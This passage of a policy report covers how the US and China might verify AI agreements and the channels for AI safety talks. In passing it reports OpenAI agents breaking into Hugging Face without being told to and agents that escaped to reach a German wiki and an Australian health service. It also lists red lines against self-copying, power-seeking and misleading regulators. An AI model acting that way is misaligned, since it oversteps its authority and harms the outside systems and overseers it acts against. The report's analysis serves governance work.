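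**Power meters** could detect AI training without relying on the chips. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the data centre's electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

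The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise training. The best one varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. The method may also work less well when a model spends most of its training attempting tasks, because that looks more like ordinary use.

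The two governments could test a meter before they agree on any limits. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force two years later, 16 years after the two countries signed it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants American officials to use the AI dialogue to prepare ways of checking agreements. Engineers could begin with one meter at a civilian data centre in each country.

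**Tracking the chip supply** would depend on American allies and partners. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make the specialised memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. China would also have to let inspectors into its own chip factories, which it is expanding to stop depending on foreign ones.

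**Whistleblowers** could expose violations without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would involve many people who might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that states could pay informants but says this may look like paying people to betray their country. A Chinese engineer who told Americans about a state project could go to prison for espionage. As AI does more of the research, projects will also need fewer people, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

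### Looking for a hidden training run

Suppose the two governments agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, and a Chinese state company secretly plans such a run using Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. The table uses Parshall's assumptions about the chips' speed and electricity use, including cooling.

| Plan | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
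| One site for four and a half months | About 10,700 | 17 megawatts |
| One site for two years | About 2,000 | 3 megawatts |
| 131 small sites for two years | About 2,100 | 26 kilowatts at each site |

The company would probably struggle to hide the fast run. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. To avoid this, the company could build underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that underwater sites are very hard to maintain, but that a disguised mine would be much easier for technicians to work in.

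If the company waits two years, satellites are unlikely to help, because it could put 2,000 chips inside a steelworks that already uses far more electricity than they would. A chip registry might show they were missing, but 2,000 chips are only 0.2 percent of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

The company could also divide the work among small sites, each of which would train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated that a run of this size over a slow internet connection would take 4,706 sites of 16 chips each and $3.8 billion of hardware. Parshall adapted Rahman's simulator, assumed a faster connection and estimated 131 sites. The gap shows how uncertain such estimates are. Nobody has yet published a run close to this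 size that used the method.

Even a 16-chip site uses as much electricity as 20 American homes. It also runs all night, when most businesses use much less, so it would be easy to notice on its own meter. The company would have to hide each site behind a larger customer's meter. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could conceal one.

If China had the same number, a random visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance (131 in 235,000) of finding part of the secret network. The chance that *n* visits would all miss it is about (1 − 1/1,800)ⁿ. Even if inspectors never overlooked a hidden site, they would need about 5,400 visits to reduce that chance to 5 percent, or 2,700 a year for two years. A government could do this in its own country, since American workplace-safety officials make about 30,000 inspections a year.

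Parshall's method is not feasible for foreign inspectors. New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. At that rate, American inspectors would have about a 2 percent chance of finding even one of the 131 sites in two years. The method also depends on accurate electricity records, but state-owned companies run China's grid, and in this example the state is cheating.

The inspectors' best hope would be a tip, because the company would need landlords, electricians and technicians at 131 sites, and Parshall expects each site to need about one repair a year. A single informant could replace thousands of random visits if the agreement let inspectors demand access at short notice.

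The company would gain little from this run. Rahman cites an estimate that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, released in 2025. After two years of hidden training, the company would have a model trained with only about one and a half times as many. A run ten times larger would need about 20,000 chips and 32 megawatts for two years, and only about 50 American industrial sites use enough electricity to conceal that.

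But the threshold would have to keep falling. Better methods cut the computing power needed for the same result by about two thirds each year, according to figures Rahman cites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training if spread-out training also keeps improving.

### What "China will cheat" rules out

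The United States should not agree to a binding limit on AI training for now, because it couldn't reliably check that China was complying. Inspectors can't yet rule out a hidden training run, so if China broke the limit secretly, the United States could lose its lead before it had proof. For the same reason, it should reject any plan that relies on China's word about secret military AI. It could still sign a promise not to use AI to make biological weapons, because it has already given up such weapons, but it should not cut its defences in return.

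A promise to give notice of the largest training runs is more practical than a promise to limit them. With meters and a few inspectors at declared data centres, a government that wanted to cheat would have to use hidden sites, where training would be slower or more expensive. The United States would give up information about American companies but not their freedom to train models, so it would lose much less if China cheated. The notices would have to leave out the details that companies most want to protect.

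The objection does not rule out the incident channel or shared tests. If Beijing hid an accident, Americans would be no worse off than without a channel, unless they had come to rely on Chinese warnings and stopped watching for rogue agents themselves. American testers can repeat China's tests on any model they can download or use. Neither arrangement requires Beijing to believe that the next American president will keep Trump's promises, because a warning is useful as soon as it arrives.

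## Other channels: scientists, companies, allies and the United Nations

The Super Intelligence Dialogue depends on the two presidents staying on good terms, and by early December its officials may not have met since September. Scientists, companies, allied governments and the United Nations also talk to China about AI. They cannot make promises for Washington or Beijing, but some can keep working when the two governments quarrel and can discuss failures that diplomats would not admit.

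### Brookings and Tsinghua

The best-documented unofficial talks are between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two teams first met in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre, Sun and colleagues. Academics, technical experts and former officials meet in third countries, with funding from private foundations. Some participants have close ties to government. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in 2025, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. The Tsinghua centre does research for China's Foreign Ministry, according to *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026).

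Several participants in the talks explained their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion. They published nothing for the first few years, which eased some of the pressure on the talks. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. These memos showed each side that the other understood the dangers, which weakened the case for rushing unsafe weapons into service.

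The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI weapon caused an accident and the players couldn't tell which country the weapon belonged to. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

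The experts agreed on human control of nuclear weapons and, Brookings reported, had also accepted by April 2024 that AI weapons must obey the laws of war. Their comparison of the two governments' military terms was published as a glossary that August. The glossary is useful because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

Members of both teams have published papers too. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* ranked possible causes of an AI crisis, and responses to them, by which the two countries should try to govern first. A Chinese reply published by Tsinghua CISS praised the ranking but expressed doubt that the governments could hold a genuine dialogue while each saw the other's defensive preparations as a threat.

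The group could not make either military more open. Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. Xiao said sanctions also made these unofficial meetings harder.

Another series of unofficial talks began discussing AI around 2018 and met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official session in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise in which a software error caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants realised that neither Washington nor Beijing would believe such an explanation, so they began drafting standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

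The conversation could be harsh. A Chinese participant once proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked whether the harm would be "one dead American." He may have been joking. The experts kept meeting, though an official delegation might well have walked out.

One American participant, a former senior official, assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, but didn't mind, because the American message would reach Beijing faster in an intelligence report.

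### Did these talks change policy?

Kahl said proudly in 2025 that Biden and Xi had endorsed a principle in Lima that the Brookings-Tsinghua group had already agreed on. The former official told DefenseScoop that without unofficial talks, AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 Woodside summit, because officials first had to get comfortable with such a complicated subject. The American team for the Thailand trip met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back afterwards, so its ideas could reach the government.

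The best evidence that unofficial talks influence governments would be a new idea that appeared first in the talks and then in a government document. One example comes from the Pugwash conferences of American and Soviet scientists, which Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* describes as a precedent for AI. In September 1962, scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed automatic instruments to detect secret nuclear tests. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept such instruments on Soviet territory.

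The Lima promise fails this test on the American side. The United States had promised human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, while Kahl was at the Pentagon. Before the Woodside summit, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House wanted to talk to Beijing about limiting AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The following June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that American officials were still seeking a Chinese commitment. The idea may well have passed from the US government into the unofficial talks.

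Influence on Beijing is more plausible. China had never made the promise before Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Chinese experts had accepted the principle at least seven months earlier, and a centre that works for the Foreign Ministry could easily have told officials what wording the Americans would accept. But neither Kahl nor the former official cited a document or a Chinese official who could confirm that this happened.

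The failure in Geneva suggests that the expert talks had limited influence. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings talks for seven years, called the official session "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Brookings had published a list of suitable topics only weeks before. Nearly five years of expert meetings had not produced an agenda that both governments accepted, though agreeing on one was a job for diplomats.

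Hass's colleague David Edelman makes the more modest argument that outsiders can develop ideas for officials, who have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and long studies, and that a government can deny any connection with an idea it dislikes.

Chinese scholars also lobbied for the present talks. According to Concordia AI, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for a new official dialogue in January 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to one that May. Zhao may have influenced the decision or known that it was coming.

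### Scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent computer scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined two colleagues in convening the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. They hoped to inform talks between governments, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

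The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
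- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The last line protects the rest, because a test is worthless if the model can hide what it is able to do.

In Venice that September, the scientists turned to enforcement. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that a model would not cross the lines. The statement adds that an international body could later set standards, and that governments could restrict market access for those who ignored them.

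Famous scientists can reach people whom American diplomats seldom see. In July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists in Shanghai signed another call for red lines, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

But scientists cannot enforce their own lines, and the wording is open to dispute. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face without being told to. Whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on what counts as "comparable harm", and nobody has the authority to decide. The Shanghai AI Lab's red and yellow lines cover several of the same dangers and come with tests, which makes them more useful to a regulator.

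### Safety institutes, standards bodies and companies

Governments have also set up technical institutes to study AI safety. In November 2024, experts from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to start a network that could share research and develop tests together, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China was not a member and had no single institute to represent it.

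Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The association links existing bodies such as Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab. Singer thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and he is unsure how much influence it has within China. American engineers who exchange findings with it will meet good scientists, but those scientists may have little say over which Chinese models are released to the public.

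Singapore offers a place for both sides to meet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), covers topics including testing models, assessing the risk of losing control of them and building secure test facilities. Researchers from American companies and Chinese universities contributed to the first edition in 2025. A list of research priorities reveals few secrets, but it does not commit anyone to do the research.

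Chinese and American engineers already serve together on international standards committees. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used a July 2026 summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to invite organisations worldwide to pool their tests. The academy once listed hazardous chemicals alongside pornography, so Americans should find out what its tests measure before joining. Standards also often take years to write, while developers release new models every few months.

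American law allows an engineer at OpenAI to talk to one at DeepSeek. Export controls generally exempt published research, but a company may need a licence to share unpublished technical details, even in conversation. The rules are stricter for organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Washington added Zhipu AI in January 2025. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the scientists' meeting on red lines. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration made exceptions for work on standards. Those exceptions would not cover a private exchange about how to break a model's safeguards.

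Competitors find it hard to test each other's models even within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI did it in 2025 and nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An American and a Chinese company would also have to deal with export law and the dispute over distillation. American rivals that agreed to delay their models together could face questions under competition law.

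Companies can sometimes help each other without meeting. Roytburg reports that when Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked its team. The team fought off the attack with an open model from China instead.

### The dispute over Bletchley

Britain invited China to the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The invitation caused a row in the governing Conservative Party, partly because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to try to include all the leading AI powers.

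He compromised on the programme. A Chinese vice-minister attended the first day, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain limited some of the second day's meetings to a smaller group without China, and that group agreed that governments should help test new models.

Bletchley did not bring China into a lasting process, since China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul. America's allies then split at the Paris summit in February 2025, where France and China signed the statement while Britain and the United States refused.

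### Should allies talk to Beijing themselves?

Several American partners now have their own contacts with China. France signed a joint declaration on AI with China in May 2024. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing in January 2026, the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi listed AI among subjects for joint research. Singapore and China have discussed digital policy regularly since 2024. The EU and China issued a joint statement on climate at their July 2025 summit, but none on AI.

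European and Chinese experts have done more in private, at four meetings held in 2024 and 2025 by Tsinghua CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation group. In one scenario, military software mistook a civilian ship for a threat, and no country had an agreed procedure for explaining the error. The experts recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers because the meetings' conclusions would otherwise have little effect. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, told European policymakers that they had openings for strategic dialogue with China.

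Allies have good reasons to talk to Beijing without waiting for Washington. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 reached a German wiki and an Australian health service, so allied countries are exposed too, and they would not necessarily receive warnings that Washington and Beijing send each other. European countries and Singapore can also keep hosting talks between experts when the United States and China are quarrelling. The EU has some bargaining power of its own, because Chinese companies want to sell AI there.

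The argument for a common front is that China could otherwise play the allies against each other. It might offer the Netherlands better trade terms in return for looser limits on chipmaking machines, or get information from one government's engineers that another government's engineers had refused to share. In 2024, Brookings urged Washington to build support among its allies while talking to China.

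In 2026, it was hard to say what a common front on AI safety would stand for. Tanner and colleagues write that after Washington held back Anthropic's Fable model, many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, wanted reassurance that they would still get the best American models. If allies had to agree on a full programme first, they might wait for years.

A smaller agreement would answer most of the objection. The allies could promise not to offer Beijing chipmaking equipment or unpublished test questions, and to tell each other what Chinese officials had said. Comparing these accounts might be useful, because if Beijing described its testing rules differently to London and Paris, it would probably be hiding something.

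### The United Nations

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss its findings. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel of 40 experts. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint them, and the United States was one of two that voted against. In its first report, published that July, the panel estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The panel's leaders declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

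All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and companies and campaigners also attended. Tanner and colleagues report that in written submissions before the meeting, governments' top priority was help with building AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups' was safety. A meeting that has to satisfy both will have little time to discuss the details of testing frontier models.

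Washington sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Roytburg. Beijing prefers the UN but is also building the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization outside it. The two powers cooperated at the UN in 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI and the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use it.

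Countries left out of the bilateral talks can speak at the UN. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many governments will judge a US-China agreement on testing by whether it keeps them from using good models, so the United States and China would need to address that concern to get others to adopt their rules.

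But the UN works slowly, and the dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some diplomats in Geneva wanted an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Edelman doubted that one organisation could handle the whole subject, because private companies, not states, develop most AI. Experts at a Brookings forum in July expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to accidents involving downloadable models.

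### Which topics belong where

The table is a judgement based on what each channel has managed so far.

| Topic | Who should lead | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Governments, with military officers present | Unofficial groups that compare definitions and test scenarios |
| Incident warnings | Governments, through a line staffed day and night | Company engineers, and allies whose networks are affected |
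| Test methods | Safety institutes and research laboratories | Standards bodies, once engineers agree that a method works |
| Domestic regulation | Regulators and scholars in unofficial talks | The UN, for countries with few experts of their own |

Reducing **nuclear risk** requires governments, because only they can change how a warning centre works, but unofficial groups can draft the wording of agreements. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants to extend the Lima promise to other strategic weapons and suggests that unofficial talks could first decide which ones. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the experts would have to propose a limit for each step of the command process.

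**Incident warnings** also need official authority, because a professor cannot promise that a duty officer will answer the phone. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two countries could cooperate on cybersecurity through agreed communication procedures. Unofficial groups could rehearse those procedures with fictional accidents, as in the exercise about the dead pilot.

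**Test methods** are better left to engineers. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, points out that the two countries can cooperate on testing without having the same laws. CNAS (2024) recommended starting with civilian AI, because it affects far more people than military AI and raises fewer security problems. But IAPS, an AI policy think tank, warns that even unofficial talks can spread dangerous know-how or reveal how capable a country's models are.

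The United States and China can discuss **domestic regulation** without a presidential summit. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) already runs unofficial talks on the digital economy, and participants published a consensus from the eighth round, held in Beijing in October 2025. Officials from California and New York could join such meetings without claiming to speak for the United States. The two states have been coordinating how they define an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues, and Chinese regulators could compare that definition with their own.
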